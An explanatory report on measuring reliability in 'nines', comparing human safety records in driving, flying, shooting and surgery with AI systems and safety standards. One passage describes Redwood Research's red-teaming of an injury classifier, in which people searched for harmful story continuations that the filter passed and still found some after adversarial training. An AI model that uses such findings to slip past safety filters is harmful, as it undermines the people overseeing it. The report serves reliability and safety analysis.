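# How reliable an AI system must be to replace a person in safety-critical work, and what each further nine costs

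## What is a nine of reliability?

In safety-critical work such as driving, flying, surgery and the use of firearms, a single failure can injure or kill somebody. Whether an AI system can replace a person in such work depends largely on how rarely it fails, which engineers measure in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and so on.

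Three nines of reliability, or 99.9%, is enough for some tasks and far too little for others. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Vance (2022) notes that the best models score about 99.9% on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. He sees little point in aiming higher, because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous. A driver with the same score would crash within minutes. Vance assumes that a driver makes about 100 decisions a mile, so one failure in 1,000 decisions is one every 10 miles, or every 20 minutes at 30 miles an hour. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly ten nines per decision on the same assumption. Much of the difference between three nines and ten depends on what counts as a failure and whether failures are measured per image, per decision or per mile.

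### Counting in nines

A system that fails on one use with probability p has −log10(p) nines of reliability. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is therefore three nines, and each further nine divides the failure probability by ten. The last column of the table uses Vance's assumption of 100 decisions per mile.

| Nines | Success rate | Failure probability | Average distance between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
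| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 0.1 miles |
| 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 mile |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 miles |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 miles |
| 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 miles |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 miles |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 miles |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | 1 million miles |
| 9 | 99.9999999% | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million miles |
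| 10 | 99.99999999% | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million miles |

Each added nine also makes the average wait before a failure ten times longer. Someone who takes a risk once a day with three nines of safety can expect a failure after 1,000 days on average, a little under three years. With four nines, the average wait is about 27 years. If the failure is irreversible, *Nines of Reliability*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, describes each added nine as a tenfold increase in expected lifespan.

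The number of nines can be fractional. By the formula, 99.5% is 2.3 nines. Halving the failure probability adds log10(2), or 0.3 of a nine. Cutting it by 80% adds 0.7, by 90% adds exactly one, and by 99% adds two. The starting point makes no difference. Going from 2% failures to 1% adds 0.3 of a nine, and so does going from one in a million to one in two million. The mathematician Terence Tao recommended the unit for this reason in *Nines of safety* (2021). In percentages, the step from 98% to 99% looks the same as the step from 50% to 51%, but the first halves the failures, while the second cuts them by only 2% and adds 0.01 of a nine.

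Fractions of a nine can also be added, whereas probabilities of failure have to be multiplied. In Tao's example, wearing a seatbelt cuts deaths in car accidents by about half, which adds 0.3 of a nine. A second precaution that also halves the risk, independently of the seatbelt, would bring the total to 0.6. Even a fraction of a nine can save many lives, since halving a country's road deaths adds only 0.3.

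### Compounding over many steps

Most tasks have more than one step. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each fails independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability (1−p)^n. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this to business workflows. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 90.4% of the time, a 100-step task 36.6% of the time, and a 1,000-step task 0.004% of the time. Adding two nines per step, for 99.99% reliability, raises the success rate of the 100-step task to 99.0%.

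Tao's shortcut is that repeating a risk n times removes about log10(n) nines. A hundred steps remove two nines, so four nines per step leave two for the whole task. Daily exposure over a year removes 2.6. The shortcut holds only while the total risk stays small. With two nines per step, it gives zero nines for 100 steps, but the exact answer is 0.2. A designer would use the shortcut in reverse to find that a 100-step task that must succeed 99.9% of the time needs five nines at every step.

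One can also express reliability as the number of steps a system can take before a person has to check its work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, calculates this number by dividing the logarithm of the target chance of an error-free run by the logarithm of the success rate per step, then rounding down. To keep the chance of an error-free run above 90%, a person must check every 10 steps if the success rate per step is 99%, and every 105 steps if it is 99.9%.

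Rare failures become likely when many people use a system, just as they do when one person uses it many times. *Five Nine Problems* describes code that failed on one input in 65,536, which is nearly five nines of reliability. Code review and limited testing with random inputs both missed the fault, and the code failed within an hour of deployment.

These calculations assume that each attempt fails independently of the others, and Tao warns against relying on that assumption for precise work. If 99 workers in 100 never fail at a task and the other always fails, a worker picked at random has a 99% chance, or two nines, of succeeding on the first attempt. The chance of succeeding on all of a thousand attempts is also 99%, because each worker gets the same result every time. The formula would instead predict at least one failure in the thousand attempts with near certainty.

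Dependence between steps can also lower reliability. AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a long series of actions, tend to do worse as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that an agent rarely recovered once it had gone wrong. Applying the formula to accuracy measured in the early steps would therefore overestimate the agent's chance of finishing the task.

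Recovery, the detection and correction of an error before it causes harm, by contrast raises reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much with a small model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a healthy run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects anything, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting the error, about six in ten survive. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in both cases, so the whole gain comes from correcting them.

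### Per use, per hour, per mile

A failure probability applies to a single use, such as an operation, a flight or a shot, while a failure rate is measured per unit of exposure, such as an hour or a mile. When failures are rare, multiplying the rate by the amount of exposure gives the approximate probability. At one death per 100 million miles, a year's driving of 10,000 miles carries about a 1 in 10,000 probability of a death. The same drivers therefore have eight nines of reliability per mile, four per year and, if Vance's guess about decisions is right, ten per decision.

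*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two benchmarks from safety engineering in one row of a table. One is a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which it gives for SIL 4, the strictest level in a general industrial safety standard. The other is the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. These can't be compared directly, because the industrial figure is a probability that applies each time a safety device has to act, while the aviation figure is an hourly rate. The aviation figure looks four nines stricter, but the actual difference depends on how often the device has to act. If an emergency shutdown system has to act once in 10,000 hours, a little over a year, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per demand comes to one dangerous failure per billion hours, the same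 rate as the aviation target.

A larger confusion is between errors and accidents. An error is a wrong action or omission, whether or not it causes harm, while an accident is an event that does cause harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares a 5% error rate in image classification, an excellent score on the ImageNet benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. It calls the gap essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. The comparison gives no unit for the second figure, and the two figures count different things. A car's vision system that labels a van as a truck has made an error, but the car may still brake correctly, and it may get another look at the van a fraction of a second later. The comparison is a fair warning that a raw classifier should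 not control anything dangerous by itself, but it is not much use for measuring how many nines are missing.

Ten nines per decision for human drivers means that about one decision in ten billion ends in a death, after the driver's corrections and any help from the road and the car. People choose wrongly more often than that, but as one reader of Vance's essay objected, drivers correct most of their bad decisions with the next one.

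Severity matters as much as the unit. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, and a single score can hide the difference between frequent minor harm and rare serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the frequency of rule violations by their average severity, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks and one that commits high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99, though they would not be equally suitable for work with patients. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

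"Six nines" could describe a superb system or a lethal one unless we also know which failure is being counted and over what unit, such as a flight or an hour. If it means that 99.9999% of flights pass without a death, someone could test the claim and compare it with the record of human pilots.

### Average cases and worst cases

An average can mislead even when its unit and severity are specified. Average-case reliability is how often a system is right on typical inputs. Worst-case reliability here means how rarely it fails disastrously on any input it meets. (Computer scientists often use "worst case" more strictly, for a guarantee that covers every possible input, which no human driver offers.) Vance's central argument is that machine learning benchmarks measure the average case, whereas a self-driving car has to match people in the worst case.

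Suppose a system for detecting pedestrians is right on every image in clear weather and wrong on one image in ten in fog, and that fog accounts for 1% of images. Its average accuracy is 99.9%, or three nines. In fog it has only one nine, and its accuracy in clear weather does not make a pedestrian in fog any safer. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), a survey of safe and reliable machine learning, describes real cases of this kind. A classifier can do very badly on groups that are scarce in its training data while its overall accuracy stays high. The survey also cites a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that did well at the hospital where it was trained and significantly worse at two other hospital networks.

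How failures are spread across tasks also matters. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half has the same success rate as one that solves every task half the time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run each task five times and score how consistent the outcomes are, giving the first agent the full mark of 1 and the second a 0. An operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it cannot do, but this wouldn't work for the second, which can fail on any task.

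### What a clean record supports

Rare failures are hard to measure because most tests will not contain any. The rule of three gives a bound in that situation. After n trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a failure support a failure probability below about 1%, which is two nines.

The rule follows from the compounding formula. If the true failure probability were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher failure probability would make 300 straight successes even less likely. Showing three nines would take 3,000 trials without a failure, four nines would take 30,000, and each further nine would take ten times as many as the one before.

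Medical researchers have long used the rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and stresses that finding no cases in a trial does not show that the drug never causes the side effect. The 3/n figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a machine. Three hundred trials without a failure in good weather support two nines in good weather, but the machine's reliability in fog remains unknown.

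## What did the first rough estimate for drivers, pilots, shooters and surgeons find?

People have driven, flown, performed surgery and fired guns for so long that their records include deaths, so we can estimate their reliability by dividing deaths by the number of chances to cause one, without the rule of three. Alyssa Vance did this in June 2022 in *Humans are very reliable agents*. Based on the essay's inputs, people have between seven and ten nines of reliability per chance to cause a death, depending on the work.

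Vance wanted to explain why self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing while programs that generate text and images were improving fast. Google's self-driving project was older than AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, yet after thirteen years Google had still not deployed it at large scale. Vance attributed this to the gap between average and worst-case performance. A text program that does well on average is useful even if some of its outputs are bad, but a self-driving car has to drive as well as a person in the rare situations where a mistake kills somebody.

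### The estimates reworked

Each estimate divides the number of deaths (fatal crashes, for pilots) by the amount of activity. For drivers, pilots and surgeons, Vance then divides the result by a guess at how many chances to kill somebody there are in each mile, flight or operation.

For drivers, this gives one death per 10 billion decisions, or ten nines. Before the pandemic, airlines flew about 40 million commercial flights a year and had a handful of fatal crashes. If there were four crashes a year, one flight in 10 million crashed. Assuming each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to make a fatal error, the probability of failure is 1 in 1 billion per chance, or nine nines. Ten crashes a year instead of four would lower this by 0.4 nines.

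For shooting, there is no need to guess the number of chances, because each round counts as one. Americans buy about 10 billion rounds a year and have about 500 accidental gun deaths, or one per 20 million rounds. For the military, Vance compares about ten accidental deaths a year with roughly 1 billion rounds fired, or one per 100 million. The surgical estimate uses cosmetic operations on healthy patients, of whom about one in 300,000 dies. With 200 chances per operation, that is one death per 60 million chances. Some of those patients die of blood clots and other problems that nobody could have predicted, so Vance treats the result as the minimum reliability an AI surgeon would need.

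| Work | Record | Assumed chances | Failure probability per chance | Nines | Nines in the printed percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion | 10.0 | 11 |
| Flying | 4 fatal crashes per 40 million flights | 100 per flight | 1 in 1 billion | 9.0 | 10 |
| Shooting, civilian | 500 deaths per 10 billion rounds | 1 per round | 1 in 20 million | 7.3 | 7.3 |
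| Shooting, military | 10 deaths per 1 billion rounds | 1 per round | 1 in 100 million | 8.0 | 9 |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million | 7.8 | 7.7 |

The last column shows a slip. The percentages that Vance prints for drivers, pilots and military shooters each have one nine more than their inputs support. Ten nines, written as a percentage, has two nines before the decimal point and eight after it, but the essay prints nine after it for drivers. The ratios that the essay gives for drivers and pilots, 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 1 billion, are correct. Anyone who took the printed percentage as a target would ask a machine to be ten times safer than the human record implies. (The surgical figures differ only by rounding.)

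### How much the guesses matter

Eight of the driver's ten nines come from the death rate and two from the guess of 100 decisions a mile. Assuming one decision a mile would give the driver eight nines, and each tenfold increase in that number would add another. Without their multipliers, pilots have 7.0 nines per flight and cosmetic surgeons 5.5 per operation. A decision may also not be the right unit. Comparing deaths per mile between a driverless car and a human driver doesn't require guessing the number of decisions.

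A fifth estimate, which Vance made for polite speech, depends more on guesses. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, and about one news story a year reports an employee abusing a customer with racial slurs. If the press reports one incident in ten, there are ten incidents a year among some 25 billion customers served, which is 9.4 nines. If it reports one in a thousand, the figure is 7.4, and nothing in the essay supports one guess over the other. Vance's experience of building an AI system for the company's drive-through is better evidence of how cautious businesses were. The language model could not generate any text, and people had to approve every spoken line in advance.

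The driver figure depends more on which harm is counted than on which unit is used. Jalopnik's *Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time*, an article on a car news site, counts crashes of every kind. Americans drove about 2.9 trillion miles in 2021 and crashed 5.25 million times, or once every 552,983 miles. That is 5.7 nines per mile, or 7.7 per decision on Vance's assumption. The article then gives 99.9982% as the standard for a driverless car, which is one nine too few and would allow a crash about every 56,000 miles.

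A commenter on another forum post, *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, put human drivers at around six nines, based on one crash in roughly 100,000 miles and several hazards in each mile. This is four nines below Vance's figure because the two estimates count different things, not because of any real disagreement about how well people drive. Counting crashes at that rate instead of deaths explains three of the nines, and counting about ten hazards a mile instead of 100 decisions explains the fourth.

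Drivers make errors far more often than they crash. *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (American Automobile Association, 1965) counted 143,695 errors, one for every 0.4 miles. At 100 decisions a mile, that is one error in 40 decisions, or 1.6 nines. Combined with the modern death rate, it would mean about 250 million errors for each death. This ratio is rough, because the two figures come from different eras and the Association evidently defined errors broadly, but it supports the objection that drivers correct most of their bad decisions. On these figures, over eight of the ten nines come from the driver's own corrections, other people's reactions, the design of roads and cars, and luck, which together keep most errors from causing a death.

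Vance called the numbers rough and expected people to be many orders of magnitude more reliable than AI however reliability was calculated. In 2022 that was a safe claim about deaths, but it was wrong about errors, because good image classifiers already scored better on easy images than the human score of 1.6 nines.

### The AI side of the comparison

Vance compared two AI results with the human figures. One was a score of about 99.9% on MNIST. An, Lee and colleagues (2020) had reached 99.91% in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* by combining the votes of several small neural networks, which leaves nine wrong answers among the 10,000 test images. The commenter gwern replied that this is practically 100%, since some of the remaining images are hopelessly ambiguous and others are mislabeled.

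Wrong labels are common in such tests. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, across ten test sets. In the two sets where the paper checked the effect of correcting the labels, the ranking of the models did not change. So a flawed test can still show which of two models is better, but if a handful of its 10,000 labels are in doubt, it cannot show whether either model reaches four nines (99.99%). Vance replied to gwern that researchers had designed most of their models and tests for tasks where 99.9% is as good as perfect, rather than for work such as operating heavy machinery.

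The other result, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was 99.997%, or 4.5 nines. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model continue short story excerpts by one sentence, and treated any sentence in which a character was injured as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, rejected any proposed sentence that did not look very safe. This removed about a third of all proposals and cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to 0.003%, a gain of 2.9 nines, with a negligible effect on the quality of the stories.

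The 0.003% figure is based on two failures in a sample of about 100,000. By the usual 95% interval for a count of two, the true rate could be about three and a half times higher or eight times lower, so the system's reliability could be between 4.0 and 5.4 nines. The figure also describes the average case, because the sample consisted of ordinary story excerpts drawn at random, although Vance introduced it as a product of research on worst cases.

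To test the worst case, Ziegler and colleagues paid people to look for injuries that the classifier would let through. Without special tools, these people took 20 minutes to find each one against the first version. The team then retrained the classifier on thousands of such examples, a method called adversarial training, and the time rose to 44 minutes. The failure rate on ordinary excerpts did not measurably change.

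Three months after Vance's essay, the team judged its own work more harshly. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Ziegler, posting under a forum name, wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system in which no one could find failures, and that the first announcement had been too positive in tone. A colleague using the team's editing tools had taken about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

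Vance's gap of "around five orders of magnitude" is roughly the difference between Redwood's 4.5 nines and the driver's ten nines. The gap depends on how many decisions a driver is assumed to make. Assuming one per mile, it would be 3.5 orders of magnitude, and assuming a thousand per mile, it would be 6.5. Both AI figures describe the state of the art in 2022. Driverless cars and general-purpose models have since built up much larger records, which have replaced digit-reading and story-writing as evidence of what AI can do.

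A reader pointed Vance to an earlier paper, Lohn (2020), *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, which compared AI with the failure rates in safety standards instead of the human record. The least demanding aviation level with a numerical target allows about one failure in 1,000 hours. A system that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 per image, about 7.6 nines, to meet that target. The lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter. The best classifiers of 2020 got more than one in 100 ImageNet images wrong. The calculation assumes that every misread image makes the whole system fail. Lohn acknowledges that the target may be unfair, since classifiers already beat people on ImageNet and engineers can build a system that is more reliable than its parts.

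### Objections from readers

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on *Humans are very reliable agents*, criticized its comparison with AI, arguing that classifying accurately is different from reliably avoiding catastrophe. People who see a picture for less than a second are probably worse than a neural network at naming what it shows. They stay alive on the road because they act cautiously when they don't understand what they see, for instance by slowing down. Vendrov guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on MNIST if they could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits.

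Another commenter, Ash Gray, asked how, since getting a network to detect when it is likely to be wrong was still a research problem. Vendrov suggested adjusting the network's confidence scores until they match how often it is right, and having it abstain whenever its confidence falls below 90%. Gray accepted this for digits but expected every harder task to need a lot of engineering. A 90% threshold alone would not deliver six nines, since it accepts answers with nearly a one in ten chance of being wrong, and by the rule of three it would take 3 million digits without an error to confirm six nines. But abstaining does improve reliability, and Redwood's filter had gained nearly three nines by rejecting doubtful sentences. A car at speed can't just try again, as a story generator can, so it needs a safe action to fall back on when its confidence is low.

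ArthurB thought the human bar was too low, because the death rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting, and a rested, attentive driver does much better. Douglas_Knight replied that the relevant driver is whoever the machine replaces. If machines replace everybody, that is the average driver, including the drunk ones. If they replace only taxi drivers, who are probably sober, the bar is higher, though cheap robotaxis might also attract people who would otherwise have driven home drunk. If impaired drivers caused half of all deaths over a small share of the miles, leaving them out would raise the bar by 0.3 of a nine. Even if they caused 90% of deaths, it would rise by only one nine. That is small next to a gap of five orders of magnitude, but it could decide whether a driverless car that roughly matches the average driver is good enough.

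Gwern also objected that the estimates leave out deliberate harm. Gwern argued that guns look very safe per round only if one ignores suicides and murders, and that passengers also die when a pilot crashes on purpose. Vance answered that murder is more like misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals, than like error. Including deliberate crashes would change the pilot estimate little. Vance cites eight suspected pilot suicides in fifty years and about a billion commercial flights, or one in 125 million, compared with one fatal crash in 10 million flights. The omission matters much more for guns. The suicide rate Vance quotes, 1 in 7,000 a year, means about 47,000 deaths a year in a country of 330 million. If half of them involved a gun, counting them would lower civilian shooting from 7.3 nines per round to 5.6.

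To defend the human record, Vance counted every waking minute near a gun as a decision not to use it on oneself, which gives a failure rate of about 1 in 3 billion, or 9.4 nines. Another reader, Steven Weiss, objected that nobody makes that decision once a minute. More than five of the nines come from these invented decisions, so the result is very weak evidence of how reliable people are. Separating error from intent is useful to an engineer, because better sensors won't stop a pilot who wants to crash. But anyone deciding whether to replace the pilot has to count both, because the machine would eliminate pilot suicides and add any harm caused by its own wrong goals.

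Several readers doubted that the nines come from people themselves, since engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving, and surgery was once much deadlier. Bucky added that people are reliable at these tasks partly because tasks at which they were unreliable would have died out or taken an easier form. JBlack replied that the source of the reliability doesn't matter. If people are safer than AI only because of training and procedures that AI cannot use, they are still safer and should keep the job. That argument holds where AI cannot use the same help, but a machine on the same road does get some of it, such as crash barriers and the reactions of other drivers. How much it gets depends on whether its mistakes resemble the human ones that engineers designed the road to handle.

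## What counts as one opportunity for error?

The same road deaths give American drivers a reliability of 6.5 nines when counted per hour of driving and 11 nines when counted per camera frame. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), a projection by the US road safety agency, puts the year's deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The table converts that rate into other units for a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, assuming Vance's 100 decisions a mile and a camera that takes ten frames a second. The yearly figure uses the average of 14,263 miles per driver from Gizmodo's reprint of the Jalopnik article on crashes.

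| Unit | Distance covered | Chance of a death | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of driving | 14,263 miles | 1 in 6,400 | 3.8 |
| Hour | 30 miles | 1 in 3 million | 6.5 |
| Trip | 10 miles | 1 in 9 million | 7.0 |
| Mile | 1 mile | 1 in 91 million | 8.0 |
| Decision | 1/100 of a mile | 1 in 9 billion | 10.0 |
| Camera frame | 1/1,200 of a mile | 1 in 110 billion | 11.0 |

The drivers are equally safe in every row. Real differences in safety are small compared with the differences between rows. In NHTSA's projection, Rhode Island has the lowest death rate of any state, 0.47 per 100 million miles, and New Mexico has the highest, 1.59. That gap is about half a nine, while switching from hours to camera frames adds 4.5 nines.

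### What a good unit must do

Comparing a person with a machine requires a unit that can be counted for both. Miles, hours and trips qualify, since an odometer and a clock work the same way whoever is driving. Nobody can count a driver's decisions, and camera frames exist only for the machine. A manufacturer could double the camera's frame rate and halve the error rate per frame, a gain of 0.3 nines, without making the car safer.

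The unit should also match the harm at issue. A passenger who wants to know the chance of a fatal crash on the way to work needs a figure per trip. Estimating how many people a fleet will kill requires a figure per mile, and NHTSA's rate suits that purpose because it includes pedestrians and others outside the vehicle. A figure per hour suits neither purpose. If a car halved its speed but killed as many people per mile, its hourly figure would improve by 0.3 of a nine, even though each trip would be just as dangerous.

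Finally, errors in one unit should be roughly independent of errors in the next. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator, defines two tasks as independent if the chance of error on one is the same whether the other succeeded or failed. Swain and Guttmann describe ignoring dependence, between tasks and between people, as the most common mistake in human reliability analyses.

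Consecutive camera frames are far from independent. At 30 miles an hour a car moves about four feet between frames, so whatever hid a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next. Suppose a vision system misses pedestrians in 1% of frames and has one second, or ten frames, to notice each pedestrian. If the misses were independent, it would miss a pedestrian in all ten frames once in 10^20 encounters. If instead it detects 99 of every 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the other, perhaps because of a dark coat, it misses one pedestrian in 100. The system has two nines per frame in both cases, but it has twenty nines per pedestrian in the first case and only two in the second.

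Decisions have the same problem. A driver who misjudges the speed of an oncoming car may decide to pull out, then to accelerate, then to keep going, and all three decisions rest on one mistake. Dividing deaths by decisions still gives a correct average, but one can't treat each decision as an independent trial with that chance of failure. Similarly, an hour of video in which the car met only a dozen pedestrians doesn't count as 36,000 trials for the rule of three.

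Miles are not perfectly independent either, since a drunk driver is drunk for the whole trip. But the dependence mostly ends with the trip, and it matters little over millions of trips by different drivers. The mile is the best general unit in the table for driving. For testing a vision system, an encounter with a pedestrian would be a better unit than a frame, because each encounter is a separate chance to hit somebody and observers can also count encounters for human drivers.

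### Failure per demand and failure per hour

Safety engineers choose the unit according to how often the system has to act. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes systems that act only on demand from systems in continuous control. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reprints an explanation from the standard's publisher, gives anti-lock brakes as an example of an on-demand system, since they have no influence on the car until the wheels start to lock. Its examples of continuous control include fly-by-wire, in which computers move an aircraft's control surfaces throughout the flight.

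Emergency systems and systems in constant use are dangerous in different ways. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a failed emergency system does no harm until somebody needs it, though the fault may stay hidden for a long time. The relevant measure is the probability that the system is in a failed state when it is needed. When a system is in constant use, a dangerous failure may cause an accident directly, so the relevant measure is how often the system fails.

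The standard therefore sets two scales for its four safety integrity levels (SILs). Systems that have to act no more than once a year are rated by their average probability of failure per demand, and systems that act more often or continuously are rated by their rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) give both sets of bands in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*.

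| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Each level spans one nine, and the hourly figures are four nines stricter than the figures per demand. The gap comes from the units, as with the emergency shutdown system described earlier. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so the two scales roughly match for a system that faces one demand a year. The figure of 1 in 100,000 that Rabanser and colleagues gave for SIL 4 is the strict end of that level's range.

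In general, the accident rate equals the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure per demand. Lundteigen and colleagues apply this rule to a system that releases gas when the pressure in a drum gets too high. For the same tolerated accident rate, the system must fail no more than once in 200 demands (SIL 2) if the pressure reaches that point twice a year, and no more than once in 2,000 (SIL 3) if it does so 20 times a year.

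A reliability figure per demand also depends on how well people maintain the system. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a shutdown system with three pressure sensors and two valves. If yearly tests find every hidden fault, the system cuts the risk by a factor of 717. If they find only 85% to 98% of the faults, depending on the part, the same hardware cuts the risk by a factor of 295, a loss of 0.4 of a nine.

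An AI system that replaces a driver controls the car continuously, whereas an automatic brake that works on demand acts only when the driver has failed to brake. Suppose a driver fails to brake for an obstacle once in 100,000 miles, and the automatic brake fails on one such occasion in 100. Both then fail together once in 10 million miles. Two nines per demand make the brake a valuable backup, but an AI driver that failed once in 100 miles would be useless.

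Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, compare an error rate of about 1% on ImageNet with the SIL limits and with a limit of one failure per 100 million driving hours for road vehicles, much as Lohn does. They grant that not every wrong label would cause an accident, but argue that the classifier must still have a maximum failure rate. It must, but that rate need not be the car's hourly limit. At ten frames a second, the hourly limit would require 12.6 nines per frame, which few drivers could achieve for each glance at the road.

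### How often people make errors

Specialists in human reliability measure errors directly instead of working back from accidents. They divide the number of times people make a particular kind of error by the number of chances they had to make it, which gives the human error probability. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data* (Kishani and Asadi, 2018), a study of storage systems, puts this probability between 0.001 and 0.1 overall, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for most safety-critical work, based on values from NASA, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol and the US nuclear regulator. The second range is equivalent to two or three nines per action.

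The nuclear handbook supports this range for routine actions. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator misreads a digital display one time in 1,000, and that a person following a procedure leaves out a given step about three times in 1,000. They estimate that people fail to join a connector properly one time in 100, based on years of records from weapons assembly. They also estimate that people use a checklist properly only half the time, and some reviewers thought even that was too optimistic.

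These figures are less certain than they look. In one experiment, British naval petty officers misread 60 of 2,520 dials, or 2.4%. A reading counted as an error if it was off by more than one in the last digit. Swain and Guttmann reasoned that a power plant can tolerate larger misreadings and that a slightly wider tolerance would cut the errors about tenfold, so they used 0.3%. Redefining an error this way added nearly a full nine. They also cite two researchers who multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008 to estimate error rates in maintenance work, which adds 2.1 nines.

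The handbook also lacks the number most important to this comparison, the probability of an error of judgment. Swain and Guttmann had too few recorded cases to estimate it. The range of two to three nines therefore covers only errors in reading, setting, connecting and remembering. It excludes errors such as a surgeon choosing the wrong operation or a driver deciding to overtake on a bend.

All these probabilities describe the chance of making an error, whether or not the person then corrects it. The handbook's example is a driver who puts the car key in upside down once in 100 attempts. Someone who starts the car three times a day will do this about once a month, and will correct it every time. Swain and Guttmann also warn against judging an error by its result. An operator who spills coffee in a control room has made the same error whether the coffee lands on the control panel or, by luck,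 on the floor.

### From a pilot's error to a crash

Trained observers have counted airline pilots' errors in flight, and their counts show how far an error rate can be from an accident rate. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), an observer takes the spare seat in the cockpit on an ordinary scheduled flight. Klinect, Murray and colleagues, in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, describe the precautions that keep pilots from behaving differently because they are being watched. Crews may refuse to be observed, the observer records no names or flight numbers, and the airline and the pilots' association agree in writing that nobody will be disciplined. Afterwards a panel checks the records and removes observers' mistakes, such as an "error" against a procedure that the airline never wrote down.

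*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports on 4,532 such flights at 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006. The observers recorded 13,675 errors, ranging from missed callouts to wrong altitude settings. That is about three a flight, and 80% of flights had at least one. If the human error probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, three errors would mean that a flight offers between 300 and 3,000 opportunities for error, which is plausible for two people working through checklists, radio calls and instrument settings.

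Crews mismanaged about a quarter of their errors. Of all errors, 6% led to another error and 19% led directly to what the audit calls an undesired aircraft state, meaning a position, speed, attitude or configuration that clearly reduces the safety margin, such as flying too fast on the approach or heading for the wrong runway. A third of flights had at least one undesired aircraft state.

The audit does not give a rate of fatal accidents, so for that last step we can use Vance's rough figure of one fatal crash in 10 million flights.

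| Event | Share of flights | Nines per flight |
|---|---|---|
| At least one crew error | 80% | 0.1 |
| At least one undesired aircraft state | about 33% | 0.5 |
| Unstable approach to landing | 5% | 1.3 |
| Fatal crash | 1 in 10 million | 7.0 |

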